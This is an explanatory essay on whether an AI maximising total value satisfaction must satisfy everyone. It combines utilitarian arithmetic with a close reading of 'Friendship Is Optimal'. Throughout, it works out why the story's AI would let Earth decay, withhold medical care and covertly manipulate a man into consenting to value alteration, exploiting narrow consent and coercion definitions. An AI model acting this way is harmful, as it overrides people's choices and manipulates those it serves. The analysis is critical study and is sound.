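# Must an AI that maximises total human value satisfaction satisfy everyone?

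## What maximising total value satisfaction means

A total optimiser is an AI that maximises total human value satisfaction. It scores how closely the world matches what each person wants, adds up the scores, and takes the course of action that leads to the largest sum. The sum can be large even if some of the scores are very low, so the wording of the goal does not settle whether a total optimiser must satisfy everyone.

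The standard illustration is *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story published under the pseudonym Iceman about an AI named CelestAI. The fan site TV Tropes summarises CelestAI's one drive as satisfying everybody's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI uploads the people who consent, which copies their minds into a computer but destroys their bodies. The people who refuse stay on a decaying Earth and die there.

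CelestAI maximises a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Iceman argued in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that no AI system then in existence had such a function. Even so, according to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most existing attempts to combine people's values in AI use some form of the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against a plan in which a single powerful AI infers the preferences of all humans, uses them to estimate a social welfare function (a rule that turns everyone's scores into one number for society) and optimises its best estimate.

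### Satisfaction and experience

The idea of value satisfaction is close to the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being in philosophy, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On the usual view, which Heathwood describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), a desire is fulfilled if the state of affairs the person wanted occurs, even if they don't know about it or feel anything. Stronger desires count for more.

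A pleasant experience is different from a satisfied preference. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, illustrates the difference. The machine gives users any experiences they like, without their knowing that the experiences come from a machine. Someone who wants to write a great novel and plugs in will have the experience of writing one, but there will be no novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* concludes that on a desire theory the desire remains unfulfilled. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) has the reader imagine being the last person alive, which removes duty to family and friends as a motive for refusing the machine. It reports that the main reason people give for their aversion is that they want to do things in the actual world.

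This difference affects what an AI would do. A woman may want the forest near her village to outlive her. If the AI cuts the forest down and shows her convincing pictures of it still standing, she may feel content, but her satisfaction score does not rise. Protecting the forest raises her score, even if she moves away and never hears of it again. An AI that scored pleasant experiences would have no reason to prefer the real forest, and would choose the pictures if they took fewer resources.

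Some philosophers doubt that events can benefit people who never learn of them. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, wanting very much for the stranger to recover, and never learning that the stranger did. He found it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better. One reply, which Heathwood discusses, is to count only what enters a person's awareness. This awkwardly implies that a spouse's affair does no harm if it stays hidden and has no other effects. Others accept that Parfit did benefit. A definition of value satisfaction doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the score measures whether the world is as the person wanted, not how good the person's life is. Someone who thinks Parfit gained nothing can still agree that the recovery made the world more as he wanted it to be.

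A person's score also depends on which wants it includes. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists would replace his actual wants with idealised preferences, the wants he would have if he knew all the relevant facts. A score for a whole life could either add up the fulfilled desires in it or reflect which life the person most wants to lead. These methods can give different results, because a person may prefer a life that contains less fulfilment. These choices change people's scores, sometimes by a lot, but a total optimiser still adds the scores in the same way.

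### The largest sum can leave someone with nothing

Suppose that an AI must choose between two options for three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and scores each person from 0 to 10.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

An AI that maximises total value satisfaction picks A over B, because Ada and Ben each gain 4 points and Cleo loses 5, for a net gain of 3. The AI gives each of Cleo's points the same weight as each of Ada's.

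In symbols, if $S_i(x)$ is person $i$'s score in outcome $x$, the total for $n$ people is

$$T(x) = S_1(x) + S_2(x) + \dots + S_n(x),$$

and the AI chooses the available $x$ with the largest $T(x)$. This is the utilitarian rule that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, set out for a fixed population, with satisfaction scores in place of their measure of lifetime well-being. They point out that the rule is unconcerned with how a given total is distributed. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 are therefore exactly as good as 6, 6 and 6, or as 18, 0 and 0 on a longer scale. They also warn against concluding that the rule ignores inequality of income. An extra hundred dollars will often do more for a poor person's score than for a rich person's, and where that is so, a total optimiser with money to hand out would give it to the poor. Cleo does badly in A only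 because, in this particular choice, helping her takes more from the other two than it gives to her.

The same arithmetic appears in technical work on AI. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), on training an AI with feedback from several parties, notes that the average value across the parties can be high while the value for one of them is low. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) includes a special case in which each person's utility rises linearly with consumption, so maximising the sum of utilities means maximising total consumption, regardless of who consumes it. Other rules would choose B, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the welfare function of a very powerful AI has an adjustable parameter for aversion to inequality, and the paper concludes that the AI's parameters are certain to differ from those of at least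 some individuals.

It matters who is in the sum. Harsanyi (2008) observes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that maximising the total and maximising the average are equivalent when the number of people is constant. In the example, the averages are 6 and 5, so A still wins. But if an AI averaged only over the people still alive, Cleo's death under option A would raise the average from 6 to 9. A total over a fixed set of people, with scores for whole lives, avoids this because Cleo's 0 stays in the sum after she dies, so her death doesn't raise the total.

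### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The claim that 8 points of gain outweigh 5 points of loss is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Harsanyi's everyday example is a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Its owner wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most, so the owner has to compare the friends' gains.

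Harsanyi separates comparisons of levels (is Cleo worse off than Ada?) from comparisons of differences (would Cleo gain more than Ada would lose?). Maximising a sum requires only comparisons of differences, but everyone's differences must be measured in the same unit. In the table, adding 100 to both of Cleo's scores changes the totals to 118 and 115, so A still wins by 3. Doubling both of her scores instead changes the totals to 18 and 20, so B wins, as it does with any multiplier above 1.6. Whether the AI leaves Cleo with nothing can therefore depend on the unit used for her scores, which her own ranking of the two options doesn't determine.

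The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential sceptic about such comparisons, and Kenneth Arrow built his impossibility theorem on the assumption that they have no meaning. Both worried that people have direct access only to their own minds. Harsanyi accepts that people sometimes misjudge what others feel, especially across cultures, but he thinks the possibility of error does not make these judgements meaningless. He admits a few hard cases, such as whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

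One way around the problem of other minds is for the AI to score preference satisfaction, setting each person's least preferred alternative at 0 and their most preferred at 10. This rescaling, called normalisation, makes the comparison a matter of observable fact, but may not make it fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a modest person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. If both get what they want, both score 10, though one costs far more to please. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* counts incomparability among the especially hard problems for utilitarian aggregation, and mentions frameworks that allow welfare to be only partly comparable between people. An AI that maximises total satisfaction needs some answer to this problem, because it can't add up different people's satisfaction without a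 common unit.

### What the sum does guarantee

A total optimiser does protect Cleo in one way. It never passes up a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

To prove this, suppose the AI has chosen outcome $x$ when an available outcome $y$ is a Pareto improvement on it. Then the difference $S_i(y) - S_i(x)$ is zero or more for every person $i$ and greater than zero for at least one, so the differences add up to a positive number. Their sum is $T(y) - T(x)$, so $y$ has the larger total, and an AI that chooses the largest total would not have chosen $x$.

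If the AI could also bring about scores of 9, 9 and 1, it would have to prefer that to option A. More generally, Cleo gets whatever she can have without lowering Ada's or Ben's score. This holds even for someone who rejects interpersonal comparison, because multiplying a person's scores by any positive factor doesn't change the sign of any difference in the proof. The guarantee would fail only if the AI gave somebody's scores no weight.

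This guarantee is narrow, though. It does not get Cleo from A to B, because that move lowers Ada's and Ben's scores by 4 points each. Whether anyone loses also depends on what else the AI could have done with the same resources. If the material that raises Cleo from 0 to 1 could instead have raised Ada from 9 to 9.01, helping Cleo is not a Pareto improvement over helping Ada. The AI would still help Cleo, because her gain of 1 is larger than Ada's gain of 0.01, but that choice relies on an interpersonal comparison, and a different comparison could go against her.

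### When the sum serves everyone

Total satisfaction cannot exceed the sum of each person's best available score. If one option gives everyone their best score at once, its total equals that sum, and any option that leaves someone short has a lower total. An AI that maximises the total must then satisfy everyone as fully as the available options allow. In this situation, satisfying one person fully does not require satisfying anyone else less. People who cared only about their own houses and gardens would be in this situation if there were enough land and material for all of them.

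Plenty of land and material may not be enough to satisfy everyone, because people also have wants about each other. In Amartya Sen's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, Prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, while Lewd would most like Prude to read it. A thousand free copies would not give both men their first choice. Similarly, if a woman who has uploaded wants her brother to join her and he wants to stay on Earth, they can't both get what they want. Where such conflicts or real shortages exist, a total optimiser makes a change that helps some people and hurts others only if the total gains are at least as large as the total losses.

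### Three senses of "required"

"Must the AI satisfy everyone?" can be a question about whether the AI's goal requires it to. If so, we can answer it by adding up the scores for each option, once we know the options and the scores. An AI that maximises the total must leave Cleo with nothing when it chooses between A and B.

The question can also be a moral one, which the arithmetic alone can't settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, utilitarianism holds that the only moral requirement is to maximise total well-being. A utilitarian who also equates well-being with satisfied preferences will think that the AI's goal coincides with morality and that A is the right choice. Someone else may hold that Cleo has a claim on the AI that no gain to Ada and Ben can outweigh. That person can accept every score in the table and still deny that anybody should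 act on the total, because, as the same entry points out, a theory of what is good for people has no direct moral implications by itself.

The question may instead be whether circumstances happen to make satisfying everyone the best way to maximise the total. They might, because the people at risk of being left unsatisfied want little, or because overriding them would reduce total satisfaction more than leaving them alone would. An AI could then satisfy everyone without any special concern for the worst off, and it could stop doing so if circumstances changed.

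People arguing about AI easily confuse these senses. Even if it would be wrong to abandon someone, that is no evidence that an AI maximising the total would refrain from doing so. If an AI looks after everyone when this takes few resources, it doesn't follow that its goal would require it to do so when this takes many. All three senses can be tested against cases from fiction, moral philosophy, AI design and the training of language models. For the people who refuse to upload, the questions are whether CelestAI's total is larger if Earth stays habitable, whether CelestAI wrongs them by letting the planet decay, and how much the uploaded population would have to give up to keep it habitable.

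## The people who refuse to upload in Friendship Is Optimal

CelestAI begins as the AI behind an online game. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a plot summary by readers, the toy company Hasbro commissions the game, Equestria Online, from Hofvarpnir Studios to profit from the popularity of its cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Hanna, who runs the studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts, builds CelestAI in the likeness of Princess Celestia, a pony from the cartoon, and gives it the single goal of satisfying everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

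Hanna has reasons to hurry. An AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio had to switch it off. Later in the story, a depressed programmer accidentally creates another AI. CelestAI destroys that AI when it is about to release a plague that would force everyone's face into something like a smile. TV Tropes mentions hints that Hanna foresees most of what CelestAI will do and prefers it to a less friendly AI winning.

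### How Earth empties

Uploading is not part of CelestAI's goal, and people who only play Equestria Online already get some satisfaction from friendship and ponies. CelestAI invents uploading because it can satisfy uploaded people more completely. Each becomes a pony and lives in a "shard", a virtual world that CelestAI designs around the values of whoever is in it. They have perfect health and do not age. After hundreds of millions of years, most show no sign of boredom.

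Many of the first people to leave Earth are terminally ill. Others are unhappy, such as David, whose loneliness makes him easy to persuade. As uploading spreads, people with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave too. Lars, who has grown rich from the game, complains that his money is becoming worthless as people emigrate. Each departure makes Earth a little worse for those who remain, which gives them more reason to follow. *Always Say No*, a spin-off by another writer, Defoloce, is set late in this process. According to TV Tropes' *Fanfic / Friendship Is Optimal*, civilisation has all but collapsed, and CelestAI enlists a former US Army soldier to reach people who have become willing to upload.

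In Iceman's story, humanity dies out on Earth a few decades after most people have emigrated. CelestAI fails to persuade the last man to upload before he dies. Shortly afterwards, it starts turning the planet into computing matter to run more of the virtual world, which kills all remaining life on Earth. It then does the same to the rest of the galaxy and begins on other galaxies.

CelestAI offers uploading only to beings that meet its definition of a human. One six-limbed alien species happens to meet it, and CelestAI persuades its members to upload. CelestAI destroys other intelligent species for their matter. The people on Earth who refuse to upload fare better than those species, because CelestAI counts them as human and waits for the last of them to die before it takes the planet apart.

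TV Tropes attributes the collapse to workers leaving and does not mention sabotage. CelestAI could therefore let Earth decay simply by not doing their jobs. We can only guess whether it could have done them, but an AI that can dismantle a galaxy could presumably keep some farms and hospitals running.

### What the consent rule allows

CelestAI's programming forbids uploading people without their consent or directly coercing them, but it defines both consent and coercion narrowly. CelestAI may arrange events so that a person ends up agreeing, because this doesn't meet the definition of coercion. As Lars discovers, saying the right words counts as consent even if the person isn't sober or doesn't understand what uploading involves.

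Readers on TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of afterthoughts about the story, point out that CelestAI never stops asking people to upload and would accept a yes blurted out in anger. In their view, someone who refuses can only commit suicide, give in, or put up with the requests for life without ever saying yes.

The consent rule gives lasting protection only to people whose chance of agreeing to upload is practically zero. Suppose that CelestAI asks a refuser once a day, and that each time the refuser has a one in a thousand chance of saying yes, independently of the other days. The chance of refusing all 3,650 requests over ten years is $0.999^{3650}$, or about 2.6%, so roughly 97 out of 100 such refusers would have uploaded by then.

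### Keep and Decay

Suppose 100 people are undecided about uploading and CelestAI can follow one of two policies. Under Keep, it keeps Earth liveable, and 50 people upload while 50 stay. Under Decay, it lets Earth deteriorate, which persuades another 45 people, so 95 upload and five die on a degraded planet. An uploaded life scores 10,000, a life on a liveable Earth scores 40 and a life on a degraded Earth scores 5.

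| | Score of those who upload | Score of those who stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 | 50 × 40 = 2,000 | 502,000 |
| Decay | 95 × 10,000 = 950,000 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 950,025 |

An AI that maximises the total chooses Decay by a wide margin.

Both the numbers and the assumption that CelestAI adds them up are invented. An instruction to satisfy everybody's values could mean a separate duty to each person or a duty to maximise the total. The story does suggest that satisfaction can be quantified. CelestAI awards uploaded people points called bits, and David, comparing two of his awards, wonders whether an epiphany really made him four times happier than a particularly good round of sex. If CelestAI maximises the total, a score of 10,000 for an uploaded life may be too low. It is 250 times the score of a life on a liveable Earth, but a life of a hundred million years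 is more than a million times as long as one of 80. But satisfaction may not grow in proportion to lifespan.

To find the general condition, let $p_K$ and $p_D$ be the shares of people who upload under Keep and Decay, $U$ the score of an uploaded life, $s$ the score of staying on a liveable Earth, and $d$ the score of staying on a degraded one. The average score per person is $p_K U + (1-p_K)s$ under Keep and $p_D U + (1-p_D)d$ under Decay. With the number of people fixed, the higher average also means the higher total. Decay wins when

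$$(p_D - p_K)U > (1-p_K)s - (1-p_D)d.$$

The left side is what the extra uploads add. The right side is the fall in the combined score of the people on Earth, partly because there are fewer of them and partly because those who remain are worse off. In the example, the left side is 4,500 and the right side is 19.75.

Decay would still give the higher total if it persuaded far fewer people to upload. If half upload under Keep and the share rises by $x$ under Decay, the condition becomes $10{,}000x > 20 - 5(0.5 - x)$, which holds when $x$ is greater than about 0.00175, or 18 extra uploads among 10,000 people. Those 18 people gain 9,960 points each, or 179,280 in all. The 4,982 people still on Earth lose 35 points each, or 174,370 in all, so CelestAI would let Earth decay.

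The same condition can also take the form

$$(p_D - p_K)(U - s) > (1 - p_D)(s - d),$$

which compares the people who change their minds with the people who don't. One person's gain of 9,960 outweighs a loss of 35 for each of 284 others.

How much the scores matter depends on how many people Decay persuades to upload. If it persuades 45 out of 100, CelestAI prefers it whenever an uploaded life scores more than about 44, which is barely better than a life on a liveable Earth. At that rate, if an uploaded life scores 10,000, CelestAI would prefer Keep only if a life on a liveable Earth scored more than 9,000. If Decay persuades only a few people in a large population, much smaller changes in the scores can reverse the result.

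If letting Earth decay persuades nobody, the left side of the second condition is zero and Keep gives the higher total. In this example, a total optimiser lets Earth decay only because doing so will change some refusers' minds. The five who will never upload are worse off because they share a planet with the 45 who will. If CelestAI could keep a small part of Earth liveable for those five alone without weakening the pressure on the others, it would, because the total would rise from 950,025 to 950,200. It would need to know who the five were, and the others would have to believe that they could not get in by pretending to be just as firm.

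The inhabitants that CelestAI creates increase the incentive further. *Varieties of Doom* says that CelestAI creates a circle of pony friends for each uploaded person and regards these friends as full people of comparable moral worth. TV Tropes, citing Iceman, reports that CelestAI values them the same as humans. Suppose CelestAI creates ten friends for each upload, each friend also scores 10,000, and their scores count toward the total. Each upload then adds 110,000 points, and the rise in uploading needed to justify Decay falls to about 0.016 percentage points.

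### The man who gets no medical help

In one scene, CelestAI lets a man die rather than give him medical aid, while still urging him to upload. Readers discussing the scene on TV Tropes suggest that her persistence could be mathematically optimal under game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

For one man, the shares in the formula become probabilities. Suppose he has a 50% chance of eventually uploading if CelestAI treats him, and a higher chance if it refuses. With the same scores as before, a rise of 0.18 percentage points is again enough to make refusing the better choice.

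But treatment also gives CelestAI more time to persuade the patient. A cured man who lives for another ten years can hear another 3,650 requests, and if he has a one in a thousand chance of agreeing to each, he has about a 97% chance of uploading. If CelestAI lets him die, it loses that chance as well as the 10,000 points. In that case, it should withhold treatment only if the fear of death has a better than 97% chance of persuading him.

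The calculation changes for someone who will never agree to upload while he is healthy. Treating him yields 40 points and no chance of an upload. Suppose withholding treatment gives a 1% chance that he panics and agrees, and he scores nothing if he dies. The expected score is then 1% of 10,000, or 100, so CelestAI withholds treatment even though he will almost certainly die. The people who object most firmly to uploading are therefore the ones this AI has most reason to threaten with death.

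His case might also affect other refusers. If they learned that CelestAI treats people who hold out, they would have one less reason to upload. A reputation for never treating refusers could persuade some of them to upload in advance, much as a government that never pays ransoms hopes to discourage kidnappers. This only works if other refusers are still alive and hear about the case.

### The parts played by the sum, the ponies and the consent rule

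A total optimiser, as defined earlier, counts every satisfied value, but CelestAI counts only those satisfied through friendship and ponies. Curing a man or repairing a power station counts for nothing unless it satisfies somebody's values in that way. TV Tropes lists a running gag in which CelestAI keeps having to add "through friendship and ponies" to its statements.

Suppose that life on Earth involves no ponies, so CelestAI scores it at zero whether or not the planet is liveable. Then $s$ and $d$ are both 0, and the condition for Decay becomes $(p_D - p_K)U > 0$, which any increase in uploading satisfies. If Decay leaves uploading unchanged, CelestAI is indifferent between the policies unless keeping Earth liveable takes resources, in which case it chooses Decay. An AI that counted all values would choose Keep in that situation if it took no resources, since Keep would then be a Pareto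 improvement. A total optimiser never passes up such an improvement, but this guarantee does not help refusers if the optimiser assigns no value to their lives without ponies.

CelestAI could still help people who refuse to upload. Some might enjoy the game on a screen, and a robot shaped like a friendly pony could perhaps set a broken leg. Its goal gives CelestAI a reason to help in these ways, but a far stronger reason to get people to upload.

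The consent rule limits what CelestAI may do and adds nothing to anyone's score. CelestAI looks for the largest total among the outcomes in which nobody uploads without having said yes. Without the rule, it could upload all 100 people by force, and the total would be 1,000,000 if an unwilling person's uploaded life also scored 10,000. That life might score far less because the person did not want it, but force would still produce a higher total than Decay if the five holdouts scored only a little more than 5 each. The refusers' wishes would therefore give them very little protection if CelestAI only maximised the total. The rule protects them completely from forced uploading, and the last man dies without having been uploaded.

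The rule also explains why a decaying Earth is useful to CelestAI. CelestAI cannot upload people by force, so it has to make them want to leave. The narrow definition of coercion lets it make refusing as unpleasant as it likes. A broader definition could have counted letting Earth decay as coercion, which would have ruled out Decay and left Keep as the better of the two policies.

| What the AI counts and what it may do | Best choice | Total |
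|---|---|---|
| Counts all values, needs consent, may let Earth decay | Decay | 950,025 |
| Counts only values satisfied with ponies, needs consent, may let Earth decay | Decay | 950,000 |
| Counts all values, needs consent, must keep Earth liveable | Keep | 502,000 |
| Counts all values, needs no consent, and unwilling uploads also score 10,000 | Upload all 100 | 1,000,000 |

The first two rows differ by only 25 points, so the pony requirement does not explain the choice of Decay in this example. An AI with a sensible view of what humans value would make the same choice if it added up the scores and faced the same narrow consent rule. The pony requirement matters when refusers could be helped at no loss to anyone, because an AI that counted all values would have a reason to help them and CelestAI would not.

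### Whether dying on Earth honours the refuser's choice

A refuser who dies on Earth has fulfilled his desire not to be uploaded. On the desire-fulfilment view, this raises his score even if his life was wretched in other ways. A score of zero would therefore be too low, unless his other desires were frustrated badly enough to cancel out the gain.

People have the same right to refuse to upload, but how much they gain by refusing depends on their reasons. Someone who would rather die than become a digital pony gets what matters most to her. Someone who refuses in order to grow old on the family farm, with neighbours and a working hospital nearby, gets very little, because Decay takes those things away.

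Adding points for this desire hardly changes the result. Suppose everyone who stays on Earth gets $r$ extra points for avoiding uploading. The five who never upload get these points under both policies, so each still loses 35 from Decay. The 45 who change their minds give up the extra points, so each gains $9{,}960 - r$ instead of 9,960. Keep wins only if $45(9{,}960 - r)$ is less than 175, so $r$ must be greater than about 9,956. Avoiding uploading would have to be worth almost as much as the entire uploaded life. Some refusers may feel that strongly, but the 45 who agree to upload once Earth gets bad enough probably do not.

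Satisfying a refuser's wish not to upload doesn't count towards CelestAI's goal, because the wish isn't satisfied through friendship and ponies. CelestAI leaves him alone because of the consent rule. The result for him is the same as if his wish counted, but his safety depends on Hanna having worded that rule correctly.

Some people might refuse to upload because they think it would kill them. One reader on TV Tropes argues that everyone who uploads in the story dies, leaving a digital copy that believes it is the same person. Some spin-off writers try to avoid the problem by having CelestAI transfer the brain one neuron at a time while the person stays conscious.

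If the copies are different people whose scores don't belong in the total, and the originals who die in the process score zero, the ranking reverses. Keep totals 2,000, from the 50 people on a liveable Earth, and Decay totals 25. Uploading nobody and keeping Earth liveable for all 100 would total 4,000. CelestAI assumes that uploaded people survive. A refuser who thinks otherwise disagrees with CelestAI about what happened to the other 95, and cannot settle the disagreement by appealing to the total, because whose scores it includes depends on whether uploaded people survive.

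### How readers judge the ending

Readers have called the ending both a utopia and a horror. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page for subjective reactions to the story, classifies it as cosmic horror and says that some fans needed the horror explained to them because they had taken the story for wish-fulfilment. The page's examples of nightmare material include the experience of the people who stayed behind and watched civilisation collapse around them.

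On TV Tropes, the horrified readers also cite the species and civilisations that CelestAI destroys as it spreads through the universe. They point out that CelestAI could show a comforting illusion to anyone inside who became concerned about the outside world, so nobody there would ever find out. They also worry about the created ponies, because CelestAI does not judge the values it satisfies. A sadist could spend eternity tormenting companions whom CelestAI had designed to be victims, and in some cases to enjoy being tormented.

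A commenter in *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the case for utopia. To the commenter, much of what is valuable in the world seemed to survive, and many people seemed satisfied. The commenter would choose that world over the present one, but denies that it is the best possible. The commenter also suggests dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia", because people may mean different things by them.

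*Friendship is Optimal*, a discussion post on the forum of the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting, gives a mixed verdict. It considers the people in the story absurdly lucky by that setting's standards. Most of humanity continues to exist as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves, with their values satisfied, which is a far better result than most attempts to build a godlike AI are likely to produce. The post adds that the setting's own superintelligence would also happily satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, but with tighter consent rules and ethical constraints.

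Much of this disagreement arises because readers compare the ending with different alternatives. It looks good compared with a plague that freezes everyone's face into a smile, but bad compared with the same virtual world plus a habitable Earth and unharmed alien civilisations. According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, although in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* Iceman later doubted that real systems resemble CelestAI. A reader can accept the story's warning about AI and still prefer CelestAI's world to the present one.

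The favourable verdicts rest mostly on what happens to the people who upload, and the LessWrong commenter would presumably be one of them. Someone who refuses must compare the life they had before Equestria Online opened with life on an emptying planet. If they wanted to go on living among the people who left, those people's satisfaction doesn't make their own life better. Most of the horrified readers' complaints are about other victims, such as the aliens and the created ponies. Even if CelestAI spared every alien species and protected every created pony, it would have the same reason to let Earth decay around the people who stayed.

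## Lars and the option of changing what a person values

A person's satisfaction score depends on how the world is and on what the person wants. An AI can therefore raise the score by changing what the person wants, without improving the world.

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, CelestAI changes what Lars values. Lars supports uploading for the money and thinks the ponies are too girly. According to TV Tropes, he gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of CelestAI's centres, and the story hints that CelestAI injected alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. He agrees to upload and becomes a pony named Hoppy Times. After a miserable first month, he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy being a pony, but that he would have refused the offer at the start. He asks why CelestAI didn't lead him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises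 that it did. It changes his brain at his request, and he spends most of his time drinking and having sex.

CelestAI may alter a mind only if the person wants this at a fundamental level and agrees aloud or in writing. It makes some changes as part of uploading, so that new ponies can control their bodies and find other ponies attractive. It can also remove boredom, so the fact that people aren't bored after hundreds of millions of years is weaker evidence that the virtual world suits them.

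Suppose Lars's old life scored 6 a month, and life as a pony scores 2 by the values he arrived with and 9 by the values CelestAI gives him. If CelestAI always scores his life by his current values, it records a rise from 2 to 9 when it changes them, though nothing around him has improved.

### Persuasion and alteration

Two readers of the story disagreed online about whether CelestAI may change someone like Lars. One would let CelestAI tell him facts he doesn't know, point out that two of his wants conflict, or offer him a new moral argument, but would forbid any change that bypasses his reasoning, such as humming a tune that happens to overwrite one of his preferences. In this reader's view, an argument leaves a continuation of Lars because it works through his own reasons, while the tune replaces him with someone else. The reader admits that this distinction is moral and does not exist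 in nature. The reader also thinks a person could want to stay as he is, and want to go on wanting that, so that no true fact would change his mind.

The other reader compared persuasion to a word ladder, a puzzle in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time. No human mind is perfectly consistent, and a clever enough AI can use each inconsistency to justify one more small change. People don't know how to define "hacking" a mind precisely enough to forbid it, and an AI under a looser definition would find another route to the same result. If the result is the same, this reader sees no rational reason to prefer one route to the other.

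Small steps can add up, but the second reader claims too much. Some words can't be turned into another word by changing a single letter, and some minds may likewise have no small step that leads away from their current values. A person can also resolve a conflict between two wants in favour of either one, so an inconsistency gives the AI a chance to change his values but doesn't guarantee the intended result. In the story, CelestAI never persuades the last man on Earth. Drugging a man also differs from arguing with him, even if nobody can say exactly where persuasion ends.

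A different problem with the first reader's rule is that it forbids getting Lars drunk but seems to allow the miserable month. During that month Lars learned that he hated being a pony, and he drew a sensible conclusion from it. He did all the reasoning himself, but CelestAI had chosen the situation he was reasoning about, and uploading had destroyed the body he might have gone back to.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has a definition of manipulation that fits the miserable month better. An AI manipulates someone if it secretly influences what they believe, feel or decide in order to serve a goal they don't know about. CelestAI is open about wanting people to upload, but it hid its plan to make Lars ask for the alteration, so by this definition it manipulated him. The timing also matters, because Lars is already miserable when he works out the plan and so still has a reason to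 ask. If CelestAI had told him before he uploaded, he would have refused.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest safeguards for a world where minds are easy to change. They warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing their motives and then be unwilling to reverse the change, because they would want to keep their new motives. One safeguard is to let an earlier saved state of a digital mind observe the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it. CelestAI could have shown a saved copy of Lars what Hoppy Times became. A copy from the end of the miserable month would probably approve, but one from before he uploaded probably would not, so the result depends on which copy has the veto.

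### Preferences that adapt to what is available

The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person forms it because of what they can and can't get, through a process they don't control. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy. Adaptive preferences are a problem for utilitarians who measure well-being by satisfied wants, because if a lack of options has shaped what people want, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the options were good.

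Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and the position of women. Sen argues that people who have gone without for a long time often stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so a measure of satisfaction understates how badly off they are. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln who accepted being paid less than the men as the way things were. Both philosophers would judge a society by what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are content.

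Decay could produce adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman wants to grow old on her family's farm, but her neighbours leave and the hospital closes. She may come to believe that farm life was always lonely, and prefer to upload. That new preference is adaptive, and CelestAI allowed the losses that led to it. Lars's request to be altered is closer to character planning, because he knows what he is asking for, although CelestAI arranged the misery that made him ask.

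CelestAI could use the same idea against the refusers. Before uploading existed, everyone had to grow old and die, and some people may have made peace with this only because they had no choice. Their attachment to a mortal life on Earth could be sour grapes too. So we can't decide whether to ignore a preference just by knowing that circumstances shaped it. Sen and Nussbaum's concern with what people are able to do does favour Keep, because it lets people either upload or live on a habitable planet, while Decay takes away the second option.

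### What a refuser would want if informed

Some utilitarians try to avoid the problem by replacing actual preferences with idealised ones. Harsanyi counts the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Lars was drunk and poorly informed when he agreed to upload, so neither Harsanyi nor Brandt would take his agreement as proof of what he really wanted.

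A refuser might believe that uploading would kill her and leave behind a program that acts like her but feels nothing. Bostrom and Shulman think that a computer emulation of a human brain can be conscious, and that a person can survive as one, much as people survive a coma. If they are right, and she objects only because she doesn't want to die, she would probably want to upload once she knew the facts. But she might also have other reasons to refuse, such as wanting to stay near her family.

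Another refuser might agree with CelestAI about everything that will happen. He accepts that a conscious pony will wake up with all his memories, but he doesn't regard the pony's future as his, and he wants his own body to go on living. CelestAI has no further facts about brains or computers to give him, so his idealised preference is the same as his actual one. An AI that scores idealised preferences therefore has to count uploading as a loss for him.

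He could still be mistaken if there is some further truth about who survives, but Parfit denied that there is one beyond the physical and mental facts. Parfit also thought that being copied is about as good as ordinary survival. That is a claim about what people have reason to care about, so someone who refuses and knows all the facts can reject it without getting any of them wrong.

It isn't always clear whether experience corrects a mistake or changes a value. A child who eats too many sweets and feels sick may stop wanting so many. Perhaps the child was wrong about what they wanted, or perhaps feeling sick gave them a new preference. The same doubt applies to somebody who dreads becoming a pony, tries it for a year and loves it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls informed preferences only a partial solution, because they can change over time. An AI that uses informed preferences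 still has to decide whether the earlier or the later ones count.

### Keep and Decay scored by earlier values

The original calculation gave 10,000 points to each of the 45 people who upload only because Earth decays. Suppose that, by the values they held before, their uploaded lives score only 5, the same as life on a degraded Earth.

| | 50 who upload either way | 45 who upload only under Decay | 5 who never upload | Total |
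|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 500,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 502,000 |
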